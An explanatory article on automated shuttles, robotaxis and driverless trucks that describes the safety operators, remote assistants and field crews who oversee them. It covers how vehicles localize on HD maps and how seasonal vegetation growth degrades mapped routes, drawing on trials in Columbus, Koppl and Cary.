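# Human stewards for automated vehicles: mapped routes, unpredictable traffic and the work people still do

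## What is a mapped-route vehicle, and who are its stewards?

A mapped-route vehicle is an automated vehicle that drives only along a fixed line or within a fixed area that someone has already mapped in detail. Streets change after they are mapped. In the Linden district of Columbus, Ohio, automated shuttles that arrived in December and were tested in winter behaved differently once spring growth appeared along the route, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Provide Careful Landscaping Maintenance along Automated Shuttle Routes* (2022). An operator rode on each shuttle to monitor its performance and deal with problems. That operator was a steward, a term for anyone, on board or at a distance, whose job is to watch over, help or take control of an automated vehicle.

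The vehicles come in four kinds, which differ most obviously in speed. Low-speed shuttles carry a dozen or so people around a campus, a downtown or a neighbourhood, generally with an attendant on board. The Linden shuttles had 12 seats and a top speed of 15 mph, according to Govlaunch's *Columbus, OH develops neighborhood autonomous shuttle route following successful downtown pilot*. Full-size buses follow a timetable in ordinary traffic, at up to about 50 mph on faster roads, and public trials have kept a trained driver in the seat. Robotaxis move at the speed of city traffic, or at freeway speed where the company allows it, and many now carry no staff. Long-haul trucks cruise at around 65 mph on a few chosen highways, and some have no one in the cab.

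Tesla's robotaxis are a borderline case. The company relies on cameras and has long argued against detailed maps, but its robotaxis still keep to fixed service areas.

### From sensor to steering

Suppose a shuttle comes up behind a parked van, with a cyclist just ahead. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points) record the scene, and software sorts the data into objects such as the van, the cyclist and the kerb. Localization works out the shuttle's exact position, often by comparing the sensor data with an HD map, a stored three-dimensional map that is accurate to centimetres and includes lanes, signals and driving rules. Prediction estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds. In this case, the cyclist will probably swing out around the van. Planning selects a path and a speed that leave room for this,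 and control turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. The loop repeats many times a second.

Each step uses the output of the one before, so an early error carries into the later steps. If localization places the shuttle half a metre too far left, the planner will keep the correct distance from a line that is in the wrong place. Changes to the street cause errors mostly in the first two steps, while unpredictable road users cause them in prediction, where even a flawless map helps little.

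One common result is the false stop, when a vehicle brakes for something that is not a hazard. For example, USDOT reports that the Columbus shuttles stopped suddenly in the colder months because of exhaust from petrol vehicles.

### The system and its limits

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineering society whose terms companies and lawmakers have widely adopted. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can together perform the entire task of driving on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people, but not choosing the destination. SAE International counts sounding the horn as part of the task, but at least some of the driverless trucks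 now hauling freight in Texas cannot sound theirs on their own, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

Every ADS on the road today has operating limits, called its operational design domain (ODD), which are the roads, speeds, weather and times its makers designed it for. One of SAE International's examples is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and only on prescribed roads. The system has to monitor its own limits and must not operate outside them. But it can enforce only the limits that someone has written down, which usually cover road type, weather, light and lane markings. A hedge that has grown half a metre since the street was mapped breaches none of these, so a vehicle can be within its operating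 limits on a street that no longer matches its map.

When an automated driving system cannot continue, it should bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable state, usually a stop, that lowers the chance of a crash. It can do this by parking on the shoulder or, if nothing better is possible, by stopping in its lane. A vehicle stopped in a live lane may still be a considerable danger to traffic behind it.

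A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving. Either the automated driving system (ADS) or the safety operator can make it, and the cause may be a fault, the edge of the operating limits, or an operator's unease about a gap in traffic. Counts of disengagements therefore include precautions as well as failures. They also exclude help given while the ADS stays engaged, such as when an empty vehicle stops and a remote worker suggests a way round an obstacle.

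### One test for the SAE levels

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 0 and 1 leave most or all of the driving to a person. Levels 2 to 5 differ in who must act when the system cannot handle a situation.

| Level | What the system does | Who must act when it cannot cope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who must watch the road throughout and may get no warning |
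| 3 | Drives by itself within its operating limits | A person ready to take over when the system issues a request |
| 4 | Drives by itself within its operating limits | The system, which must reach a minimal risk condition unaided |
| 5 | Drives wherever a typical human driver could | The system, as at Level 4 |

At Level 3 the person may look away from the road, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover. The person must still notice an obvious breakdown, such as a burst tyre, without being told. Few vehicles work this way. Carmakers become liable for the driving at Level 3, and S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes them pulling back, with BMW discontinuing its "eyes-off" system in this year's 7 Series facelift and analysts expecting Mercedes-Benz to do much the same. For shuttles, robotaxis and trucks,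 the important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 4.

It is easy to read too much into a vehicle's automation level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A Level 4 test vehicle is still Level 4 with a safety operator aboard, not Level 2. "Level 4" also means little unless one knows the operating limits, since airport people movers on enclosed tracks have met the definition for decades. USDOT describes the Columbus shuttles as equipped to achieve Level 5, but that label fits poorly because they kept to set routes and had serious trouble with mild fog and light snow.

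### Three jobs

The safety operator rides in the vehicle and can take control at once. Reports also use "attendant", "safety driver" and "supervisor" for this job, but these titles don't make clear how the job differs between vehicles. An operator may sit at a steering wheel or stand in a shuttle that has none.

A remote assistant helps a vehicle from a distance, while the automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving. When the vehicle meets a situation it cannot resolve, it sends a request, and the assistant answers a question or suggests a path. In an example from SAE International, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane. The assistant sees on the cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed.

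In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person steers and brakes in real time. In everyday use, "teleoperation" covers both remote driving and remote assistance, which is why SAE International avoids the word. The distinction also affects the level of automation. A system that relies on a remote person to take over when it fails belongs at Level 3, even if nobody is in the car. Some companies appear to allow for both kinds of remote work. Tesla's safety statistics include any reportable collision in which a remote operator was assisting the car or had taken control of it, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026).

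Remote assistance is becoming a recognized occupation. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, published voluntary guidance on it that covers baseline training, qualification, refresher and remedial courses, interface design and staff well-being (AVSC, 2026). The refresher courses suggest that companies expect the job to last more than a year or two.

The field crew go out to vehicles that nobody can free remotely. They drive the vehicle away, tow it or repair it, and may have to deal with police or firefighters at the scene. SAE International has no separate name for them and lists their tasks under "fleet operations", along with dispatching and maintenance. They get less attention than the other two groups, though their work may become more awkward as more vehicles are built without manual controls. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million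 Autonomous Miles* that Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. A crew member therefore cannot drive it away in the usual way.

### American services in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest American robotaxi operator. Its commercial service carries passengers with no staff on board. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) also reports a target of 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, which would have meant doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Stumpf adds that Waymo will need more remote staff as it grows.

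Tesla's fleet is harder to count. Companies that run automated vehicles commercially in Texas have needed state authorization since 28 May 2026, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that the state's register listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles on 17 November. Tesla Mag had counted 970 Teslas there three weeks earlier. Registration does not show that a car is carrying riders, so these counts are upper bounds on the working Texas fleets.

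Tesla runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat in several cities in Texas and Florida. In California, where its service area stretches from San Jose to Berkeley, all its robotaxis had safety drivers in October 2026, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December, but Kothari could not establish whether the total included supervised driving. Tesla separately counts miles with no safety employee on board, which totaled about 3.1 million on 18 October.

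Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was still giving free rides in San Francisco on a much smaller scale. Customers without an invitation had to start at one storefront and choose from about a dozen destinations.

Aurora hauls freight with nobody behind the wheel on Texas corridors such as Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston. Financial Express, citing The Wall Street Journal, put the fleet at 30 trucks, with a plan for 200 by the end of 2026. In late October, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*, Aurora had a little over 20 more trucks built and ready to join the fleet, and expected its factory line to reach 20 trucks a week in early December. On those numbers, the target of 200 trucks in service by the end of the year looks hard to meet.

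Tesla's cars have a steward on board in one state and none in another. The presence of a steward is therefore a poor guide to what the car can do, and an empty driver's seat is a poor guide to how much remote help the car gets.

### Four senses of "need"

People who argue over whether automated vehicles still need stewards often mean different things by "need". A vehicle may need a steward for safety, meaning that more people would get hurt without one. It may need one to keep the service running, because without help it would stop harmlessly but stay there. The law may require a person, or a task that only a person can do. Passengers may also need somebody, however well the vehicle drives.

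Remote assistance belongs by definition to the second sense, since its purpose is to let a trip continue. In principle, a Level 4 vehicle that gets no answer waits, but a car waiting in a fast lane is a hazard. And if the assistant wrongly judges that the bag is empty, the vehicle drives over whatever is in it. Some of the work that keeps the service moving therefore also has to meet a safety standard.

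The legal need for a human can change overnight while the other needs stay the same. US federal rules require a truck driver who stops on a highway shoulder to set out warning triangles around the truck, which a truck with no one aboard cannot do. In 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration granted an exemption that lets driverless trucks use warning beacons on the cab instead. This removed one legal need for a human without changing how well the trucks drove. Land Line reports that an association of owner-operators and the Truck Safety Coalition both objected that the agency was relaxing a safety standard with too little information. Aurora responds that it had shown the beacons would probably be at least as safe as the triangles. Although the exemption concerned the third sense of need, both sides were arguing about the first.

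Improving the automated driving does the least to reduce passengers' need for human help. Even if a shuttle no longer brakes for leaves, someone who cannot manage a wheelchair ramp alone still needs a person at the stop, and someone who will not share an unstaffed shuttle with strangers late at night may need one too.

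## How does a vehicle find its place on a stored map, and when does that fail?

A vehicle that follows a stored map needs to know its position to within a few centimetres, and GNSS (satellite positioning) alone is not that accurate. Signals reflect off buildings, and the resulting error can exceed 3 metres, according to *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026). That is roughly the width of a traffic lane. Vehicles get a more precise position by matching their lidar data to the walls, kerbs and poles on the map. This works well on most city streets but is less dependable on open country roads, after roadworks and in deep snow, so a steward may have to help.

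### Making the map

The 2017 Digibus trial in Koppl, an Austrian village ten kilometres east of Salzburg, shows how people made such maps for early automated shuttles. From April to November, a non-profit research institute ran a shuttle built by the French company Navya on 1.4 km of public road between the village centre and the main bus line. The shuttle made 240 drives and carried 874 people, always with a trained safety operator aboard. The road climbs at up to 8%, and most of it has no lane markings. Other traffic drove at up to 60 km/h, while the shuttle kept to 16 km/h.

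A driver first steered the shuttle along the route at about 1 metre per second, slower than a normal walk. A one-way pass takes 23 minutes at that speed. The lidar recorded the surroundings as a point cloud, and software worked out the shuttle's path through it. Technicians then deleted cars, cyclists and pedestrians from the cloud by hand, because anything that later moves away is a false landmark. They smoothed the recorded path into the line that the shuttle would follow, and added a speed for each stretch, the priority rules at junctions, and the stops. Test drives and corrections to the path then alternated until the people in charge were satisfied, because there was no standard procedure for judging the quality of a map.

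The shuttle could not handle a left turn on the priority road by itself, so the technicians added a planned stop to the path, where the shuttle waited until the safety operator triggered the turn.

Mapping a new city still starts with a human driver. Waymo (2020) described its staff driving sensor-equipped cars down each street, and Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* reports the same practice before launches in new regions. The map then gives the car information it may be unable to sense from its position, such as a stop sign that faces the traffic on a side street.

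The work after the mapping drive has changed most. *Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the automated-truck company Bot Auto that builds its maps without manual editing and updates them daily. It merges several trips over the same road, so a truck that blocks the lidar's view on one trip doesn't leave a hole in the map. Map formats are less settled. Digibus Austria (2021), the successor to the 2017 trial, listed open formats such as OpenDRIVE and Lanelet2, but in 2024 shuttle makers still had their own requirements, and no common standard set a minimum number of landmarks.

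### Matching a scan to the map

Scan matching resembles laying a tracing over a drawing and sliding it about until the lines coincide. The lidar supplies points p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, measured from the vehicle. Each has a partner q₁, q₂, q₃ on the map. The software looks for the rotation R and the shift t that minimise

E(R, t) = Σᵢ ‖R pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

R rotates the scan and t shifts it. The double bars stand for the distance between a moved sensor point and its map point. The software adds up the squares of these distances. The R and t with the smallest total give the vehicle's heading and position on the map.

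The formula requires knowing which map point matches each sensor point, but these matches are unknown at the start. The usual solution is an algorithm called iterative closest point (ICP). It starts from a rough position, pairs every sensor point with the nearest map point, computes the best R and t for those pairs, moves the scan, and pairs the points again. With the pairs fixed, the computation is short, since the best shift moves the centre of the rotated scan onto the centre of the matched map points. The loop ends when the error is small enough or after a set number of rounds.

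A poor starting estimate can lead to a wrong final position. On a street with a row of identical lamp posts, an estimate that is several metres out may cause the vehicle to match its scan to the wrong post, and the fit will still look excellent. *Data Association Using Innovation Projections for Landmark-Based Localization* describes incorrect pairing as a well-known source of navigation error.

Because the distances are squared, a point 2 m from its partner counts 400 times as much as one 10 cm off, so a parked van missing from the map can shift the estimated position sideways. To limit this, Baril, Deschênes and colleagues (2022), in *Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests*, used only the closest share of the pairs. Their system also measures each distance at right angles to the local surface, which lets points slide along a wall without penalty, and it raises an error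 if the result is too far from the starting estimate.

Scan matching also needs fixed features to match. Among buildings, shifting the scan in any direction increases the total error. On a straight road between meadows, the scan can slide forwards or backwards by a metre or more with little change in the error. At Koppl, lidar positioning was therefore reliable in the village centre, where buildings served as fixed references, but not on the open stretches beyond it. Road markings could not have helped, because most of the route had none and the shuttle did not use cameras.

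Highways also have few distinctive features, but the trucks that Cheng and colleagues describe make fuller use of them with a two-layer map. One layer divides space into 0.8 m cubes and stores the shape of the surfaces inside each cube. The other divides the ground into 12.5 cm squares and stores how strongly each reflects laser light, which distinguishes lane markings. For every scan, the software scores 8,000 candidate positions around the predicted one against both layers, then estimates the truck's position as a weighted average of the candidates. When many candidates score almost equally well, they spread widely around that average, and the software uses the spread to measure uncertainty.

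### Combining the sources

Lidar matches arrive about ten times a second in the truck system, and the vehicle moves in between. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and turning, fill the gaps, often with help from sensors that count wheel rotations. They work without any view of the surroundings, but their small errors add up with distance. Most systems therefore predict the position from the vehicle's motion and then correct the prediction with the match. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which in its simplest form is

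new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The weight K is the prediction's variance (its uncertainty squared) divided by the sum of the prediction and measurement variances. If the prediction is uncertain by 30 cm and the lidar match by 10 cm, K is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01), or 0.9. A match 20 cm to the left of the prediction then moves the estimate 18 cm to the left. On a featureless road the match becomes less certain, K falls, and the estimate depends more on the motion sensors. A real filter does the same for position, speed and heading together.

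The Koppl shuttle combined lidar, satellite, wheel and inertial data, and also checked the lidar and satellite positions against each other. Its satellite positioning relied on RTK, a correction signal from a nearby reference station that improves accuracy to the centimetre level. This signal mattered most on open stretches, where the lidar had little to match against the map.

Satellite positioning had gaps too. A basic fix takes four satellites, and a fifth lets the receiver check for one faulty signal (Nayak and Barth, 2025, *The Role of Integrity Monitoring in Connected and Automated Vehicles*). The Navya shuttle required at least 14, and in bad weather it sometimes had fewer in view. It also needed a correction signal, and an internet-based service proved unreliable because mobile coverage varied along the road. Navya therefore set up its own reference station on the hill opposite, in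 line of sight of the entire route. Few routes have a hill like that, and even with the station the shuttle occasionally lost the signal and stopped at once each time.

The trial team still thought RTK was the most promising approach for rural roads. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues' trucks use GNSS only to find a starting position, because patchy RTK coverage and mobile service make it fail too often. Better sensors may explain much of the difference. The Koppl shuttle positioned itself with two 16-layer lidars, while each truck carries four 128-line lidars and a map of road texture as well as shape, so it can match its scans to the map in much emptier surroundings.

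### Deciding whether to trust the position

A position estimate is safe to use only if the vehicle can also calculate how large its error might be. The software calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should not exceed at a chosen level of confidence, and compares it with the alert limit, the largest error that the task allows. If the protection level is higher, the system has to raise an alert within a set time and stop steering by that position. The abrupt stops at Koppl were service failures, but a shuttle should stop when its position becomes doubtful. Engineers developed this method for aircraft in the 1980s, and Nayak and Barth survey attempts to adapt it to roads, where reflected signals are more common and lanes leave less room for error.

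Nobody can measure the true error during a drive, so the comparison doesn't use it. The outcomes below assume an alert limit of 1.5 m. The figures in the third row come from an example by Nayak and Barth, and the other rows are illustrations.

| Protection level | True error | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.2 m | The vehicle drives on, and its position is good |
| 2.0 m | 0.2 m | The vehicle gives up a position that was in fact good |
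| 0.4 m | 1.0 m | The vehicle drives on with less room than it has calculated |
| 0.4 m | 1.8 m | The vehicle leaves its lane, and no alert sounds |

Nayak and Barth call the last case "hazardously misleading information". Their example of 1.5 m, half the width of a lane, is generous, because a car in the middle of its lane would cross the line well before drifting that far. Cheng and colleagues require highway trucks to stay within 20 cm sideways, 50 cm lengthways and 0.3 degrees of heading.

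The scheme depends on a realistic protection level, which is difficult to calculate for lidar. *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization* (2025) describes a neural network that predicts the uncertainty of a match from a single scan, before the matching begins. This could warn of a featureless stretch. But the network uses only the scan, so it cannot detect when the map is out of date.

### Old maps in a changing forest

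Two recent studies from the same forest north of Quebec City tested how much a place can change before its map stops working. They used a half-tonne robot carrying a 128-channel lidar, a radar and cameras.

Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026), in *One year in a forest*, recorded 64 km of driving over twelve months and ran nine positioning methods on the data. Five of the nine could use a stored map. For these, the team built one map each from June, October and January recordings, then tried to locate the robot on each map with data from August, November and March. The two routes totalled just over 4 km. The team deliberately tested a worst case by never updating the maps between runs.

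One lidar method's error exceeded 2% of the distance travelled in only two winter cases, although the method broke down on the November recording, which the team attributes to a probable software fault. The other lidar method, which Baril and colleagues had built for this same forest, finished most of its runs, but its error reached 44.5% when it used winter data with the summer map. Wheel and inertial sensors alone, without a map, drifted by an average of 3.6% over the year. The study counts a run as failed only if the method stops early, so a method can finish the course while reporting positions that are badly wrong.

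That lidar method crashed and lost 32% of the run with the January map and the March recording, even though both came from winter. Radar positioning failed at or near the start whenever either the map or the new data came from winter. The two camera methods did worse. One lost its place within 100 m on every map from another date, and the other never found a starting position except on the recording the team had used to build the map.

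In the earlier study, *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation*, Boxan, Krawciw and colleagues (2025) tested maps of different ages as snow built up. A person drove the route once and the robot then repeated it from the recorded map, much as at Koppl. In March 2025 the robot attempted a 570 m route from recordings that were 4, 44 and 113 days old. The oldest dated from November, before any snow had fallen, and by March the snow was more than a metre deep.

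With the 4-day-old map and radar, the robot completed the route by itself. With the 44-day-old map, it drove 91.8% of the way autonomously and never lost its position, but someone had to take over at a gate where snowdrifts made the old path too hard to drive. With the 113-day-old map, it got only as far as a sharp turn. A person moved the robot further along the path, but the radar still could not find a match, and the team called off the run. The study gives an autonomy rate of 84.1% for this attempt, which overstates the robot's progress, since the study lists only 218 m of autonomous driving on a 577 m path.

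Lidar matching also failed on the November map, beside ploughed snowbanks up to 3 m high. The team restored it by discarding every point less than 1.5 m above the sensor, so that the software matched treetops and other tall objects instead of snow. Lidar's overall performance is unknown because the robot's battery ran out and corrupted the logs.

These results come from one robot on one route over very few runs, and the maps differed in more than age. The robot had wheels in November and tracks in March, and on tracks in deep snow it could no longer turn on the spot. With the January map, the radar system estimated that the robot was about 15 cm from its path, while GNSS put it 77 cm away. Boxan and colleagues suspect that the satellite reference may have shifted between the two dates. If it did not, the robot was about five times as far from its path as its software estimated.

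### What carries over to streets

Scan matching is easier on city streets than in a forest because people plough the streets and sweep up the leaves, and buildings keep their shape all year. A shuttle on a paved road also stays fairly level, whereas the forest robot tilted as it climbed the snowbanks, so its flat radar beam pointed at the ground on one side and the sky on the other. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, their own system and two widely used open-source ones, Apollo and Autoware, passed on every urban clip.

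The forest percentages do not indicate lane accuracy. They describe drift over stretches of 100 to 300 m on tracks where the robot had a corridor 10 m wide, while a truck has to be accurate to within 20 cm at every moment.

Large changes in sparse surroundings can still make it hard for a vehicle to find its place on a map. Cheng and colleagues selected 23 difficult highway clips from Texas, with repaved roads, changes in the height of the roadside (usually from mowing) and large trucks that blocked the lidar's view. Apollo failed on 11 of them and Autoware on four, while the Bot Auto system passed them all. Repaving disrupted methods that rely on road texture because the new lane markings were in different places. When there were trucks on both sides of the vehicle, the shape of the surroundings became uncertain, but the lane markings still fixed its sideways position. Having two map layers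 helped because each kind of change usually made only one of them unreliable.

In this study, a company tested its own product on clips it had chosen for their difficulty, so the failure counts are a poor guide to how often such trouble occurs. Cheng and colleagues also leave out cases in which shape and texture change at once, which they consider rare. That is probably true in Texas, but a northern operator could not assume it, because deep snow buries the lane markings and reshapes the roadside in the same night. Falling snow seems to matter less for positioning. In an earlier trial in the Quebec forest, with 18.8 km of autonomous driving, Baril and colleagues found that snow on the ground, rather than falling snow, disturbed the matching. Falling snow did stop shuttles at Koppl, but that was because their sensors mistook large flakes for obstacles.

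### Three faults that look alike

When a shuttle stops for no visible reason, it may have the wrong position on a correct map, the correct position on an outdated map, or a correct map that doesn't show what matters in that situation. Someone watching from the pavement can't tell these faults apart and may simply blame the map, but each needs a different repair.

If a vehicle gets its own position wrong, for example because of a reflected satellite signal, it will also misplace the lane, the kerb and the stop line, all by the same amount. It may detect the error, because its lidar, satellite and wheel data will probably disagree. The solution is better sensing or a system that stops the vehicle in time, since resurveying the street would not correct the error.

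If the map is outdated, a vehicle can calculate its position correctly and still be wrong about the road. A truck may locate itself from the terrain and a bridge overhead, then follow a lane's old position after a repaving crew has moved it. At Koppl, the safety operator drove past roadworks manually, and if the works were going to last, somebody had to redraw the path. An outdated map can also cause positioning errors, because the vehicle uses the map to locate itself. In one of the Texas clips, repainted markings biased the position from the texture-based method, while the shape-based method remained accurate. Plant growth can have a similar effect.

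The clearest example of an item missing from a map comes from Phoenix, where an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph while pulling over in an alley in May 2024. Yellow lines on both sides of the alley marked the way for vehicles, and Waymo's map did not include the hard edge of the road, according to The Robot Report. The software had also assigned a low damage score to the pole. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 672 vehicles, as ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* reports. The recall report published by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2024), lists the remedies as new software that responds better to poles and a map update that added a hard road edge between such objects and the driveable surface.

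The reported causes include neither a positioning fault nor a change in the alley. The pole had not moved, so the car's scan would probably have matched the map well. The car also had no evident reason to ask a remote assistant for help, because its software did not treat the pole as a serious problem. A safety operator in the car would at least have had a chance to brake.

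## What does growing vegetation do to a mapped route?

Unlike the utility pole in Phoenix, hedges, grass and trees change throughout the growing season. "Vegetation drift" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term, for how roadside plants gradually change after someone maps or tests a route. It covers four problems. Branches can grow into the space the vehicle must keep clear. Changed foliage can shift the vehicle's estimate of its position. Leaves can hide people, vehicles or signs, and a tree canopy can weaken satellite reception.

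### Branches in the corridor

A low-speed shuttle follows a stored path, and its software checks a corridor around that path for obstacles. In a 2023 trial in Bond Park in Cary, North Carolina, the shuttle left automated mode and stopped completely whenever an obstacle came too close, according to the town's dataset from the trial, *CASSI in Cary's Bond Park Disengagement*. The system then prompted the attendant to take control until automated driving could resume.

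Suppose a shuttle is 2.1 m wide, like the Navya model in Cary, and its software keeps a margin of 0.5 m on each side. The corridor it needs clear then reaches 1.05 + 0.5 = 1.55 m from the centre line. On the day of the mapping, the tip of a branch is 1.8 m from that line, or 0.25 m outside the corridor. If the branch grows 2 cm a week towards the road, it enters the corridor after 0.25 / 0.02 = 12.5 weeks. A route mapped at the start of March would work well until late May, and then the shuttle would stop at the same spot on every trip.

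The North Carolina Department of Transportation's final report on the trial, *CASSI in Cary's Bond Park* (2023), gives 12 feet as the preferred lane width for the Navya shuttle. The edge of such a lane is 1.83 m from its centre, so a gardener could reasonably consider the branch's starting position in this example to be clear of the road.

Small changes to the figures greatly affect the timing. If wind swings the branch by 15 cm, the first stops come after five weeks, and only on windy days, which makes the cause harder to find. If a crew cuts the branch back to 2.3 m, it takes more than 37 weeks to grow back, longer than most growing seasons.

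Real plants also grow in bursts. For *When and Where Localization Fails* (2025), Dannaoui, Laconte and colleagues scanned a wooded park in Clermont-Ferrand, France, every week from February to April. They counted the points in each scan that lay more than 0.3 m from anything on a reference map. The median share of such points rose from 0.72% in week eight to 1.63% a week later, after heavy rain and warm weather. A crew that trims on fixed dates could easily miss such a burst.

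A vehicle is sometimes right to stop for a branch, because a thick one can break a window or a sensor. A lidar scan measures the branch's shape but not its stiffness.

### A hedge that moves the vehicle

Plants can also affect a vehicle without touching its corridor, because it finds its position by minimising the squared distances between its lidar points and the map. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the software has matched 100 points. Sixty lie on walls and kerbs that have not moved, and 40 lie on a hedge that has grown 0.4 m towards the road. The pairs stay fixed, and the software can only shift the position sideways. The best shift under plain least squares is then the average of the offsets:

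(60 × 0 + 40 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.16 m

The software now places the vehicle 16 cm closer to the hedge than it really is. To get back to its line, the vehicle steers 16 cm towards the middle of the road. A slow shuttle in a wide lane could probably tolerate this, but for a highway truck it would use up most of the 20 cm sideways error that Cheng and colleagues allow.

Robust weighting reduces the shift by giving less influence to points that fit badly. One common choice is the Cauchy weight,

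w = 1 / (1 + (r/c)²)

where r is the remaining distance between a point and its partner, and c is a scale that the designer chooses. If c is 0.1 m, a point that is 0.4 m off counts only one-seventeenth as much as a point that fits perfectly. The software computes the weights, finds the best position, and repeats both steps until the position settles. The table shows the resulting error for different amounts of hedge.

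| Points on the hedge, out of 100 | Error with plain least squares | Error with Cauchy weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 cm | 0.6 cm |
| 40 | 16 cm | 1.7 cm |
| 70 | 28 cm | 39 cm |

With 70 points on the hedge, robust weighting makes the position estimate worse. Most of the points now fit the same wrong position, so the method discounts the walls instead of the hedge. This is a good reason to want plenty of hard surfaces beside a route, whatever software the vehicle uses.

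Actual matching is messier because the software pairs the points again after every move. Hedges that grow equally on either side of the route would also pull the position estimate in opposite directions and largely cancel out, though they may leave the sideways position uncertain. Dannaoui and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity where their path ran between dense plants.

Their positioning test used a map from the week after gardeners had pruned the trees and simulated lidar scans from the week before, so it resembles a route that was mapped after trimming and has since grown back. At about 200 positions along 680 m, they started the matching from 30 slightly wrong estimates and applied a Cauchy filter. The median error was between 0.1 and 0.2 m when the software measured distances at right angles to the local surface, and occasionally reached 0.25 m when it measured them from point to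 point. Some of this error came from the 10 cm of random noise the team had added to the scans. They did not report the same test on an unchanged scene, so it is unknown how much of the error the plants caused.

Forty moved points in a hundred is also a severe case. Even after the burst of growth in week nine, new points made up at most about 4% of the points anywhere in the park. From the second week to the ninth, the median share of new points was higher every week on a nearby university campus than in the park, partly because of parked vehicles. Early spring growth is therefore a fairly small change compared with those on an ordinary street, although the scans ended before summer.

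Cutting plants back can cause the same kind of error as letting them grow. Cheng and colleagues report that mowing can lower the roadside surface by a metre, and that grass fills most of the lidar's view on some highways. Apollo and Autoware each failed on two of the seven highway clips that included such a change. Bot Auto deals with the problem partly by removing the affected ground from its maps. A shuttle operator could avoid some of these errors by trimming plants before mapping the route.

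Lidar probably works better than cameras around foliage. *GOOSELoc* (2026) tested how well ground-level sensor data could be matched to aerial images on off-road terrain. Positioning was hardest when the trees had leaves, because the canopy hid the ground from above, but lidar's advantage over cameras grew from winter to summer. The task differs from driving on a street-level map, and the typical errors of more than 10 m would be too large for keeping a lane. The results still suggest that the shapes of things change less with the seasons than their appearance does.

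### Hidden people and weaker signals

A leafy hedge at a corner can hide a child or a cyclist until they enter the road. Human drivers have the same difficulty, and the National Academies list clear sight lines at junctions and on curves among the benefits of controlling roadside plants. A mapped vehicle has one advantage, because its map can include a stop sign that leaves have covered, but the map doesn't show whether anyone is behind the hedge.

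Vegetation that hides pedestrians from the sensors is harder to notice than a branch in the corridor, because the branch makes the vehicle stop too often, which annoys people and leaves a record. If a pedestrian is hidden, the vehicle stops too late, but there may be nothing to record until somebody steps out. A low number of disengagements is therefore weak evidence that the sensors have a clear view.

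Tree canopies also block satellite signals during the growing season, as Boxan and colleagues note in their study of the Quebec forest. A survey done under bare branches in February may find good reception on a route where it will be much worse in June. Vehicles are most at risk if they depend on satellite positioning where the lidar has little to match against the map.

The Cary trial shows how hard it is to prove from a log that foliage causes signal loss. The North Carolina Department of Transportation reported that the shuttle lost its signal 35 times in 13 weeks, and that 33 of those losses came in the last four weeks, from early May. The department does not blame new leaves, and the weekly figures fit that explanation poorly. The shuttle had no losses from mid-April to early May, when most trees there already have leaves. It then had 21 in a single week in mid-May, and only four in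 each of the next two weeks. The category also includes lost mobile data connections, so a fault in the equipment or the network seems at least as likely.

### What three shuttle trials found

The Linden shuttles in Columbus, which the team tested in winter, are the clearest case of poor timing. USDOT advises operators to consider the time of year when they evaluate a route and to stay in regular contact with the landscaping staff. The advice is sensible, but USDOT does not report how many stops there were or whether the spring growth blocked the shuttles' path or interfered with their positioning. The shuttles carried passengers for only two weeks, in February 2020, then delivered food from July 2020 to April 2021, so most of their driving among leafy plants was probably on delivery runs.

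The Cary project followed a similar schedule. Its operator, the Florida company Beep, mapped the route on 9 February 2023, and passenger service began on 6 March. The project's planning table lists no completion date for trimming because the trees were bare at the launch. The final report nevertheless advises future operators to trim plants routinely, keep the route as unchanging as possible, and check whether dense tree cover affects satellite reception. It also recommends routes with regular vertical surfaces, such as poles, walls and buildings, for the lidar to match.

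Cary's disengagements provide little support for the advice on trimming. Vegetation was not among the five leading causes, and all the other causes together accounted for only 21 of the 179 disengagements. But the trial ended on 2 June, just as a slow-growing branch like the one in the example would have reached the corridor. The advice seems to rest mainly on how the shuttle works, which is reasonable.

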